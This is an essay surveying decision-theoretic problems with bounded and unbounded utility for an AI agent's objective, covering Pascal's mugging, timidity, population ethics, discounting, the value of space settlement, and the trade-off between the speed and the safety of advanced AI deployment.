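Expected utility theory rests on axioms about rational preference, and Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the standard sets of axioms imply that utility is bounded. The St Petersburg game shows why. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 happy days if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected number of happy days (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4 and so on), so the expected number is infinite.

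The continuity axiom rules this out. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, must be worse than B. Let A be the game, B 1,000 happy days and C nothing. Any chance of playing, even one in a trillion, has an infinite expected total, so an agent with unbounded utility prefers it to the 1,000 days. Russell and Isaacs (2020) write in *Infinite Prospects* that such an agent cannot give the game any value that an outcome could have.

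Other sets of axioms allow unbounded utility. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gives one that covers some gambles with infinitely many outcomes, provided that every gamble covered has a finite expected utility. *Utility need not be bounded* amends another standard set to treat the St Petersburg game as a special case and exclude stranger games. The axioms thus require a bound only if the agent must rank every conceivable gamble. But an agent with beliefs as broad as those in de Blanc's proof can't exclude the troublesome gambles, because every action it takes is such a gamble.

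### Timid, reckless or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you have one more year to live and the devil offers you a series of trades. Each trade gives you ten times as many happy years but multiplies your chance of getting them by 0.999. If you accept 50,000 trades, you will almost certainly die that night. The table shows the offers and their expected utility for an agent whose utility is 1 − exp(−years/100).

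| Trades accepted | Happy years | Chance of getting them | Expected years | Expected utility with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 10 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 9,960 | 0.996 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻²¹ | about 10⁴⁹'⁹⁷⁸ | below 10⁻²¹ |

An agent that maximises expected years accepts every trade. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it prefers an arbitrarily tiny chance of some enormous payoff to any certain good. The bounded agent stops after three trades. It would refuse the fourth even if the devil offered 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years instead of 10,000, because no number of years would make it accept an extra 0.1 per cent risk. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if, in some cases, no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight decrease in its probability.

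The only other option is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If transitivity holds and each trade is an improvement, the last offer must be better than the first, which is recklessness. Someone who finds the last offer worse must reject either one of the trades or transitivity. For an agent that maximises expected value, being timid is the same as having an upper bound on value.

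### The price of timidity

Timidity doesn't need exotic probabilities to produce strange choices. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss in which a timid agent gives up 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and settles for 10¹⁰, to avoid one extra second of misery on tails. Kosonen's version uses happy lives and headaches. Let the agent's utility be 1 − exp(−N/10), where N is the number of happy lives in billions, and suppose that a headache is as bad as a millionth of a happy life is good. The agent has two options:

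- Option A gives 500 billion happy lives on heads, and one person has a headache on tails.
- Option B gives 10⁸⁰ happy lives on heads, and two people have headaches on tails.

On heads, with 500 billion happy lives, utility is within 2 × 10⁻²² of its maximum, so the extra lives in option B can add no more than that. On tails, the total is near zero, and the second headache lowers utility by 10⁻¹⁶. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the headache counts about 500,000 times as much as all the extra lives, and the agent chooses A.

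Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity in small steps. Suppose a plan has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. It could be changed so that, if it works, it saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 the rest of the time. This looks clearly better. Each further step multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one life from the smaller. After 1,000 steps in all, the plan has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can say that this is no better than the original plan, but it must then reject at least one of the steps.

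Kosonen proves that bounding total welfare can also lead an agent to choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose a disaster threatens 100 billion people. The first plan has a 60 per cent chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The second is certain to save half of them, chosen by lottery. Each person is more likely to be saved under the first plan, but the formula above scores it 0.60 and the second 0.99. Many people would also be reluctant to risk losing everyone, but the agent would choose the second plan even if the first had a 99 per cent chance of success.

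A mugger could threaten suffering instead of promising happiness, and the formulas above set no minimum for utility. Adding a minimum would block the threat, but Kosonen shows that the agent might then accept a chance of vastly more unhappy lives in return for an equal chance of one more person getting a lollipop. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound even less plausible than an upper one, since extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

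### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A designer could tell the agent to ignore very unlikely outcomes instead of bounding its utility. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. But the designer has to decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* observes that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, so the threshold should probably be lower than that. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled threshold and admits that its answer is somewhat arbitrary.

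Ignoring every probability below a fixed threshold fails when small risks add up. An AI that ignored a one-in-10-million risk of killing someone, and took it 10 million times, would have a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one person. What the AI ignores also depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes, because even a likely benefit consists of many slightly different possibilities, each of which may fall below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. But an agent following their version would still prefer one life at a probability just above the threshold to 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability just below it.

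Kosonen thinks the hardest problem for this approach is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent makes willingly but that is certain to leave it worse off. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million and holds a ticket for a two-round lottery. It has a 1.5-in-a-million chance of reaching the second round, where a coin toss decides whether it wins 1,000 happy years. Its overall chance of winning is 0.75 in a million, so it treats the ticket as worthless. It would give up a minute of happy life to exchange the ticket for one that gives 100 years to anyone who reaches the second round. If it gets there, it prefers the coin toss to a certain 100 years, so it gives up another minute to switch back. Whatever happens, it would have done better to keep its first ticket. It could avoid the loss by committing never to switch back, but then it would have to turn down a trade it prefers.

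### A penalty on claims of great influence

In 2007 the economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability of any claim that one person controls the fate of many others. If a mugger says that 10¹⁸ lives depend on your wallet, at most one of those people could be in your position, so you should divide the probability of his claim by about 10¹⁸ before looking at any evidence. The penalty grows as fast as the number of lives he claims, so claiming more lives no longer helps him. It also breaks an assumption of de Blanc's proof, because the probability of an environment now falls proportionally as the number of lives at stake rises.

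But as Kosonen points out, a mugger can offer a longer life to one person instead of help to many, and it is not surprising that people have great influence over their own futures. The penalty would also apply to real opportunities. If 10¹⁶ people might live in the future, there is about one person alive today for every million of them. An agent using the penalty would start out very sceptical that people alive now can decide whether those future people ever live, and would need strong evidence to change its mind.

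### Accepting fanaticism

A designer could also leave utility unbounded and accept the consequences. Philosophers often call this view fanaticism, which is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Kosonen gives an argument for fanaticism that resembles one by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. Suppose an agent can either create one happy life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of creating 1,000,001. A distant planet that the agent can't affect has between 0 and 1,000,000 happy lives. Every number is almost equally likely, and the number is 0 exactly when the gamble would succeed.

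With the safe choice, the total across both planets is between 1 and 1,000,001. With the long shot, it is 1,000,001 if the gamble succeeds and between 1 and 1,000,000 if it fails. If the chance of 0 on the distant planet is very slightly higher than the chance of each other number, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe choice to reach any given total. The long shot therefore seems better overall. If a planet that the agent can't affect should make no difference to the choice, the long shot is better even when that planet is ignored. The same reasoning works for any probability of success, however small.

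The argument is strong for gambles with finitely many outcomes, but Kosonen shows that its two principles contradict each other when extended to games like St Petersburg. A fanatical agent is also open to a money pump. Suppose it holds a St Petersburg ticket that gives one extra day. Its prize will be finite, so once it knows the result it will pay $100 to exchange the prize for a new ticket without the extra day. If it foresees this, it will pay $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, although it could have kept the original ticket for nothing.

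A designer who is unsure whether value is bounded might want to combine both views. Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent that weights theories of value by their probability and maximises the expected result becomes reckless if it gives any weight to a reckless theory. An objective that is 99 per cent bounded utility and 1 per cent an unbounded sum of welfare has no maximum, so a mugger could still exploit the agent by making a large enough promise. To prevent this, the designer would have to bound the combined score.

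## Does a bounded utility function make additional people matter less?

A bound that stops Pascal's mugger also makes utility rise more and more slowly as the number of good lives grows. This resembles a variable-value view, a population axiology on which an extra good life adds less value the more people there already are. But a bound on the total welfare of a whole history still ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as total welfare does, while variable-value views can rank them differently. A designer who bounds an AI's utility only to prevent reckless gambles is therefore not committed to a variable-value view, which is disputed in population ethics.

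### Hurka's and Ng's views

The philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced variable-value views in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed one in 1989 under the name Theory X′. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the simplest version as

V = (average welfare) × g(n)

Here n is the number of people, and g increases with n by smaller and smaller amounts, approaching a ceiling. While the population is small, g can be almost linear, so the view behaves like the total view. Once the population is very large, adding people barely changes g, so the view behaves like the average view. Hurka's more general version also applies an increasing function to the average.

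One attraction of such views is that they avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the total view's implication that, for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. The table compares three populations using the same curve for the bound and for g, with a scale of 10 billion. A life with welfare 0 is neither good nor bad.

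| Population | Total welfare (billions) | Bounded total: 1 − exp(−total/10) | Variable-value: average × (1 − exp(−n/10)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion people at welfare 1 | 20 | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| The same people plus 20 billion at 0.4 | 28 | 0.939 | 0.687 |
| 1,000 billion people at 0.1 | 100 | 0.99995 | 0.100 |

The bounded total ranks outcomes in the same order as the plain total, as it did for the three futures at the start, so it also implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The variable-value view reverses the order. In the second row, 20 billion people with good lives join the population and harm nobody, but they lower the average, and the larger g does not fully make up for this.

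Adding 1 billion people at welfare −1 to the first population would give it a variable-value score of 0.794. The view therefore ranks adding a billion people with bad lives above adding 20 billion with good ones. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and Kosonen cites it as a problem for the average view. The bounded total avoids it.

The two formulas give the same result whenever everyone has a welfare of 1, as in the first row. This makes them easy to confuse in examples where all lives are equally good.

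### What changes under risk

Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of U = 1 − exp(−N/10¹²), where N is the number of good lives in the whole of history. A future of 10¹³ good lives has 99.995 per cent of the maximum utility. If the agent could turn it into a future of 10³⁰ good lives, at a 0.005 per cent risk that nobody lives at all, it would refuse, because success would add at most 0.0045 per cent of the maximum, which is less than the expected loss. On the total view, the gamble would be worth taking even with only one chance in 10¹⁶ of success.

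With smaller numbers the agent hardly departs from the total view. It needs a 50.025 per cent chance of 2 billion lives to give up a guaranteed 1 billion, compared with 50 per cent under the total view.

An agent that maximises the expected value of Hurka's simplest variable-value formula departs from the total view in different cases from one that maximises the expected bounded total. If the number of people is fixed, Hurka's formula is proportional to total welfare, so the agent ranks gambles as the total view does. Suppose 100 billion people will exist whatever happens, and the choice is between a guaranteed average welfare of 0.5 and a coin toss between averages of 1 and 0. An agent using Hurka's formula is indifferent, while one using the bounded total, with the scale of 10 billion, prefers the guarantee, which scores 0.993 against 0.5 for the coin toss.

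Whether the bound makes each additional life less valuable depends on what "value" means. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish two reasons for refusing the 10³⁰ lives. Value may have a ceiling, so that 10³⁰ lives are hardly better than 10¹³. Or value may have no ceiling and the agent may be averse to risk. In that case 10³⁰ lives are 10¹⁷ times as good as 10¹³, but still don't justify a 0.005 per cent risk. Both accounts predict the same choices, but Beckstead and Thomas think the second requires an implausibly extreme aversion to risk.

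Some philosophers, such as John Broome, think the question of how much better one outcome is than another is at best ambiguous, and let choices between gambles define the answer. By that definition, the bounded agent's value function flattens, and additional people add less value. A designer who thinks amounts of value have a meaning apart from gambles can instead say that every life adds the same value and the agent is merely cautious about risk. Either way, the agent would choose two extra lives over one if both outcomes were certain.

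### A gamble that is better for one person and worse for nobody

With a bounded utility function, a person's interests count for less in possible histories where many other people live well. An agent can therefore choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody, as in the disaster example. This violates a principle Kosonen calls ex ante Pareto.

A variant of one of her examples uses the formula with a scale of 10¹². A coin toss decides whether 10¹³ people all have good lives (heads) or all have neutral ones (tails). The agent can't change this, but it can offer Alice a side bet on the same coin that gives her ten more happy years on heads and takes away one happy day on tails. Alice would gladly take the bet, and it affects nobody else. But when 10¹³ others have good lives, an extra happy day adds only about 1/22,000 as much utility as it does when the total is near zero.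 The agent therefore gives Alice's ten years on heads about as much weight as a sixth of a day on tails, and refuses the bet for her. It would accept only if she stood to gain more than 60 years.

Kosonen also proves that the conflict doesn't depend on Alice's own attitude to risk. Suppose Alice would win or lose the same amount of welfare, δ, on a coin toss, and the toss is at least as good for her as leaving things alone. The agent must then accept it however much welfare other people have. If they have a total of δ, the step in utility from δ to 2δ must be at least as large as the step from 0 to δ. If they have 2δ, the step from 2δ to 3δ must be at least as large again, and so on. The steps never shrink, so utility can't have a maximum. If leaving things alone is at least as good for Alice as the toss, the same argument applied to lower and lower totals shows that utility can't have a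 minimum. A utility function with both a maximum and a minimum must therefore violate the principle in some case.

This result is awkward for a designer whose reason for accepting the total view is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed the ex ante Pareto principle and that expected utility theory applies both to what is good for each person and to what is good overall. From this he proved that overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. That sum has no maximum, since there could be any number of people. The designer can't use this argument to justify adding up welfare and then bound the sum, because the bound violates ex ante Pareto. Kosonen doesn't conclude that ignoring tiny probabilities is better, since that also violates ex ante Pareto.

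Variable-value views satisfy the principle when every outcome of the gamble has the same number of people, at least if each person's good is their expected welfare. They can violate it when the number varies, because a change in one person's welfare then counts for less in outcomes with more people.

### Where the designer puts the bound

A designer could instead bound each person's welfare or the reward at each step. Reinforcement learning programs often clip each reward to a fixed range to make learning more stable.

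A bound on each person's welfare limits what one life can contribute. If a life of x happy years scores 1 − e^(−x/100), one life of 1,000 happy years scores almost 1, while ten lives of 100 happy years score 0.63 each, or 6.3 in total. Each extra person with an equally happy life adds as much as the one before. This kind of bound therefore doesn't limit total utility, and a mugger could exploit the agent by promising happy lives for more people.

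Bounding the utility of each time step makes additional people matter less only if they live at the same time. Suppose the score for a century is 1 − exp(−n/10), where n is the number of people alive in billions, and the agent adds up the scores of all centuries. If 1,000 billion people live in one century, the total is about 1. If 10 billion live in each of 100 centuries, the total is about 63. The agent would therefore prefer to spread a given number of people over many centuries.

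This changes the ranking of the three futures used at the start to compare discounting, horizons and bounds. Future A has 1 billion people in each of 10 centuries, B has 1 billion in each of 1,000 centuries, and C has 1,000 billion in each of 10 centuries. All the lives are equally good.

| Where the bound applies | A | B | C | What could still raise the score without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
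| Each person (score in billions of lives) | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | More people |
| Each century | 0.95 | 95 | 10 | More centuries |
| The whole history | 0.63 | about 1 | about 1, slightly above B | Nothing |

With a bound on each century's utility, B ranks above C even though C contains ten times as many people. If the designer adds a discount factor of 0.9 per century, B's score falls to 0.95 and C's to 6.5, so C ranks above B again. An objective with both a bound and a discount factor gives less weight to people who live later and to people who live in centuries with large populations.

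The effect of bounding utility at each step also depends on how long a step is. If the designer uses one-year steps instead of century-long ones and keeps the same scale, 1,000 billion people who all live through the whole century score about 100 instead of 1, even though their lives are the same.

### People the agent cannot affect

If N counts every good life in history, it includes people who died long ago and any beings on distant planets. The agent can't help or harm them, but they may affect how it treats everyone else. Let B be the number of lives outside its control, N the number it can affect and K the scale. In the exponential form,

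U = 1 − exp(−(B + N)/K) = 1 − exp(−B/K) × exp(−N/K)

The background B only multiplies the last term by a constant. If B is uncertain but independent of the gambles the agent faces, the constant becomes an average, which is still the same for every option. The agent's beliefs about the past therefore don't affect its choices.

A different bounded function, total/(total + K), doesn't have this property. Adding N lives to a background of B raises it by

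(K/(K + B)) × N/(N + K + B)

The first factor is the same for every option, so the agent chooses as if it had no background and its scale were K + B. A large background therefore makes the function almost linear over the range the agent can affect. The table shows how likely 10³⁰ lives would have to be before each agent gave up a guaranteed 10¹³ lives, with K at 10¹².

| Lives outside the agent's control | 1 − exp(−total/K) | total/(total + K) |
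|---|---|---|
| None | 99.995 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 10¹⁵ | 99.995 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10¹⁸ | 99.995 per cent | 0.001 per cent |

An agent with the second function should therefore consider historical and astronomical evidence about long-dead and distant people before deciding how much risk to take with the living.

The exponential form can also give bad results when the background is correlated with the gamble. Suppose that, as far as anyone knows, the human past is equally likely to have been great, containing the equivalent of 10¹³ good lives, or mediocre, containing 10¹². The agent can buy only one of two vaccines against a disease whose present form depends on which past is the real one. The first works only if the past was great, and would save 8,000 people. The second works only if it was mediocre, and would save one. With K at 10¹², a life counts about 8,100 times as much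 after a mediocre past as after a great one, so the agent buys the vaccine that would save one person.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines an argument for fanaticism that Beckstead and Thomas raised, based on this sort of "strange dependence on space and time". The vaccine example supports the argument because the people who might be saved have the same needs in both cases. An agent could avoid the problem by counting only the lives it can affect, but that creates other problems.

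### Variable-value views in a large world

Variable-value views also depend on people the agent can't affect. Suppose Z people with an average welfare of c exist whatever the agent does, and it adds n people whose total welfare is T. The average welfare of everyone changes by

(T − nc)/(Z + n)

If Z is much larger than n, the denominator hardly depends on the agent's choice, so an agent that cares about the average ranks its options by T − nc. Philosophers call this a critical-level view, which adds up how far each person's welfare exceeds a fixed level, here c. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views converge on the same critical-level view, since g has almost stopped rising when the background is large. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they also define a stronger kind of convergence, in which the two views come to agree not only on which outcome is better but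 also on how much better it is.

A thousand extra people then matter a thousand times as much as one, which Hurka's and Ng's formulas were meant to prevent. If c is zero, the variable-value view behaves like the total view and can even favour a huge number of lives barely worth living over a smaller number of excellent ones.

The real background population could be very large. Tarsney and Thomas put the number of humans who have ever lived at about 10¹¹. If 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any time in the past 66 million years and a tenth of them died each year, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, with mice as the standard, still leaves about 2.3 × 10¹³. There may also be life elsewhere, and more than 99 per cent of it would be too far away for us to affect.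 These estimates are rough, and the average welfare of wild animals is even more uncertain than their number.

To work out the effect for the average view, Tarsney and Thomas suppose that 10 billion people are alive now and that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it does, 10¹⁷ people with an average welfare of 2 will live later. An agent can either raise the present generation's welfare from 1 to 1.5 or improve humanity's chance. With no background population, the improvement would have to be 25 percentage points to be worth as much as the gain in present welfare. With a background of 10¹³ beings whose average welfare is zero, about 0.0125 points would be enough. With 10²⁰, the figure falls to 0.0000025 points, almost the same as on the critical-level view. Tarsney and Thomas draw the same practical conclusion for variable-value views only tentatively, because it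 depends on how quickly g flattens.

To keep the original view, one could tell the agent to count only beings it can affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that the agent would then sometimes make the world as a whole worse to improve its own part of it. They also show that two agents with the same objective could work against each other. Suppose each agent cares about the average welfare of everyone in its own future. The first agent can create one person with welfare 0, who dies before the second agent acts, or one with welfare −1, who lives on. The second agent then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

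If the earlier person has died, the second agent creates the one person, because an average of 6 is better than 5. If the miserable person is alive, it creates the three, because 3.5 is better than 2.5. The first agent foresees this and creates the miserable person, because by its own count the miserable person followed by three happy ones averages 3.5, while the neutral person followed by one happy one averages 3. Both agents would have preferred the neutral person followed by the three happy ones to this outcome.

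A single agent that bounds only future welfare with N/(N + K) can disagree with its later self in a similar way. People who will live in the next century count toward its total now but not after the century is over, so its attitude to risk changes. The exponential form avoids this if the number of people in the next century is independent of later gambles.

Sensitivity to distant populations could also let others manipulate an agent. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way holds the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy holds the total view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with welfare near zero and send us proof. We would then act almost as if we held the total view. Similarly, someone could make an agent with the N/(N + K) bound more willing to gamble by creating enough good lives beyond its reach.

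### Bounding the universe or humanity's difference

A designer who wants a bounded utility function must therefore decide whose welfare it counts. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare the options while asking how hard it would be for humanity to reach a future at least half as good as the best it could achieve. They count a future as half as good as the best one if it is as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction. They call a moral view fussy if few likely futures would be at least that good, and easygoing if many would.

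The total view sets a demanding standard for a near-best future. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best future's value. A bound on utility might seem to make this standard easier to meet, because a "common-sense utopia", in which 100 billion happy and free people live in our solar system at any one time, could then come close to the maximum.

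Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a bound on the value of the whole universe will make little practical difference. Humanity can probably change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough interval, so the bounded view behaves like the total view. This holds for N/(N + K) when the background population is large. It fails for the exponential form, whose curve bends just as sharply over the next 10¹² lives however many people have already lived. For that form, the change must be small compared with the scale K, and a change that is tiny compared with the universe may not be.

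The other option is to bound only the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that this violates stochastic dominance, because an agent may reject an option that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given level of overall goodness, and more likely to reach some. In the earlier case, where a distant planet's population made a long shot look better overall, an agent with this bound would still choose the one certain life. The bound must also be low enough for humanity to get near it, or the view again behaves like the total view.

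The designer must then decide how to combine good and bad lives. Joint counting subtracts the bad from the good and applies the bounded function to the result. Separate counting applies the function to each and then subtracts. Suppose the function is 1 − exp(−x/2), and humanity can produce either 10 units of good with 1 of bad, or 5 units of good with none. Under joint counting, the mixed future scores 0.99 and the purely good one 0.92. Under separate counting, the purely good future still scores 0.92, but the mixed one scores 0.60, because the value of 10 units of good is close to the function's ceiling while the single unit of bad counts heavily.

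Moorhouse and MacAskill consider counting good and bad separately more natural, but this approach is also fussy. If one star system of happy people reaches half the maximum, and good and bad count equally, then one star system of miserable people takes away half the maximum, and filling every reachable galaxy with good lives could not make up for it. On such a view, preventing small amounts of suffering would matter far more than adding any number of happy people.

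Joint counting is easygoing, but it means that tiny changes can have enormous effects. A future with a million galaxies of good lives and a million galaxies of equally bad ones has the same value as extinction, because the two cancel out. Adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great.

Joint counting can also favour extinction if utility has no lower bound, as with the formula 1 − exp(−N/10¹²) when N can be negative. A future with 10¹³ good lives scores almost 1, but one with 10¹³ equally bad lives scores about −22,000. Suppose humanity has a 99.995 per cent chance of the good future and a 0.005 per cent chance of the bad one. The expected utility is about −0.1 and extinction scores 0, so the agent would prefer extinction. On the total view, the same prospect is worth almost 10¹³ good lives.

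Moorhouse and MacAskill also think a minimum would be implausible, for much the same reason as in Kosonen's lollipop example. With separate counting, an agent near the minimum could make that kind of trade even without a gamble.

They also consider someone who divides their confidence equally among three of these views, one with no bounds, one with only a maximum, and one with both a maximum and a minimum. If the three views agree on how much better the best future is than extinction, the common-sense utopia comes out just over half as good as the best future. But this method makes the influence of the unbounded view depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what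 it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd. Under the comparisons between views that they find more plausible, the unbounded view has the most influence over choices between futures that are all better than extinction.

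## How does discounting change the value of settling space and the cost of delay?

If a good life counts equally wherever and whenever someone lives it, nearly all the value humanity could create lies beyond the Earth. Every year's delay in settling other star systems then prevents an enormous number of possible lives. Even so, an agent that doesn't discount has little reason to hurry if hurrying is dangerous. Discounting at 1 per cent a year would give it much more reason to hurry, although it would then give weight to far fewer of those lives.

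### Lives lost through delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost for each century that settling space is delayed. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars. His main estimate assumes that people could live as computer simulations, that one star could power 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

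A more cautious estimate counts only biological humans. If 10¹⁰ of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10¹³ lives. Bostrom declined to rely on a much larger published figure, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, because it assumed that people could exploit every physical process that now runs down unused.

These figures count as losses on the total view, provided that the new lives are worth living and the objective does not discount them.

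Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling space sooner, even though, on those assumptions, bringing settlement forward by one second seems to do more good than almost any charity could. Extinction would lose the whole future, whereas a delay loses only the time it lasts. Because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years (1 per cent of a billion). People could realistically cause or prevent delays of only years or decades. He therefore advises utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!", meaning the risk of extinction or of any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

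### Galaxies slipping out of reach

The expansion of the universe sets a separate deadline for reaching distant galaxies. Because the expansion is accelerating, light that leaves the Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and the number of galaxies within it at about 20 billion. This distance shrinks by about one light year each year, so about three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable.

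Three galaxies are about one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2 per cent and a billion years about 20 per cent. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain reachable. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed could reach only a thousandth of the volume, but they would lose almost the same proportion of it to a delay. All these figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy driving the expansion stays constant.

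Ord argues that the proportion of galaxies lost to delay matters more than the number. He argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the ships faster, the launch more likely to succeed or the resulting civilization better by one part in 5 billion. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) rejects "a grand strategy of haste" for this reason.

His argument compares delay with other ways of improving the same future. It doesn't remove the problem of excessive sacrifice, because three galaxies could hold far more people than the Earth.

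### Cubic growth at 1 per cent a year

Suppose ships leave the Earth in all directions at a constant speed, the stars are evenly spaced, and every settled star supports the same number of people. The settled volume then grows with the cube of time. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, year t contributes an amount proportional to

t³ × e^(−t/100)

The settled volume grows by a fraction 3/t each year, which is 3 per cent in year 100 and 1 per cent in year 300. The contribution therefore peaks in year 300, and after that the weights shrink faster than the settlements grow. Half of all the value arrives by about year 367. The share that arrives after year t is

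e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t/100

which is 1 per cent at year 1,000. The first 1,000 years therefore contain 99 per cent of the value of an endless expansion.

Even at the speed of light, the ships would by then have travelled only 1,000 light years, about a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way. The Virgo cluster, the nearest cluster of galaxies, is 50 million light years away. At 1 per cent a year, a life there has a weight of at most about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, so any plausible number of lives there would together have almost no weight. Bostrom suggests that his conclusion could survive some discounting, but for lives that far away the rate would have to be very low. At any rate above about 0.0002 per cent a year, 10³⁸ lives in the Virgo cluster would together count for less than one life now.

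Nearby stars can still matter a great deal to a discounting agent. There are roughly 0.004 stars per cubic light year around the Sun. If each could support as many people as the Earth as soon as ships arrived, expansion at a tenth of the speed of light would have about 100 times the discounted value of the Earth alone. This value is proportional to the cube of the ships' speed, so at 2 per cent of the speed of light it would be slightly less than the Earth's. Expansion that began 300 years from now would be worth only a twentieth as much as expansion that began today.

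### Trading speed against safety

If the expansion starts a year later, every settlement comes a year later, so the discounted total falls by 1 per cent. That is about 50 million times the proportional loss without discounting. Discounting shrinks the value of the distant future, but it also makes starting the expansion early much more important.

Suppose settlement depends on a new technology. Deploying it today would carry a 20 per cent risk of human extinction, and safety research halves that risk every ten years. An agent that cares only about settlement should wait as long as each year of research raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the year's delay reduces the value of settlement. This is Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for collecting a growing reward.

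| Objective | Cost of a year's delay | Best wait | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 1 per cent a year | 1 per cent | 7 years | 13 per cent |
| No discounting, horizon of 1,000 years | 0.4 per cent | 18 years | 6 per cent |
| Discounting at 0.1 per cent a year | 0.1 per cent | 38 years | 1.4 per cent |
| No discounting or horizon | 1 part in 5 billion | 260 years | 3 in a billion |

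A finite horizon has an effect similar to discounting because the settled volume is largest just before the end. With a 1,000-year horizon, half of the value lies in the last 160 years, and a late start removes years from that period.

The last row assumes that waiting carries no risk of its own. If humanity also faced a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction from other causes, and the technology would remove it, the undiscounted agent would wait 38 years and accept a risk of 1.4 per cent. For this decision, the background risk has the same effect as a discount rate. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two kinds of risk for highly capable AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

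A bound on total utility reduces the loss from delay even further. If the bounded formula has a scale of 10¹² lives and 10 billion people live on Earth in each century, Earth alone would produce more than 99 per cent of the maximum utility within 50,000 years. An undiscounted agent with this objective would gain almost nothing from other galaxies, except as insurance against a disaster on Earth. Bostrom allows for objectives in which extra people add less and less, provided that some significant part of the objective keeps adding up people's welfare, but an objective with a bound on the whole total has no such part.

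Combining the bound with discounting can make delay matter again. If the designer discounts lives at 1 per cent a year and then applies the same bounded formula, expansion at a tenth of the speed of light has a discounted total of about 10¹² lives, well below the level at which utility nears its ceiling. A year's delay then lowers the agent's utility by about 0.6 per cent.

### Counting only people who already exist

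Bostrom's 2003 argument gives weight to people who may never exist. The same paper considers a person-affecting view, on which the agent's duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. This view gives more reason to favour speed, because only rapid progress would keep people alive long enough to benefit from settlement.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies a person-affecting view to AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. He counts only people alive now, who on average have about 40 years left. If superintelligence brought rejuvenation treatments that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. In his simplest model, launching at once raises life expectancy if the risk x that everyone dies satisfies

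(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97 per cent passes the test. This model offers only a choice between launching now and never launching.

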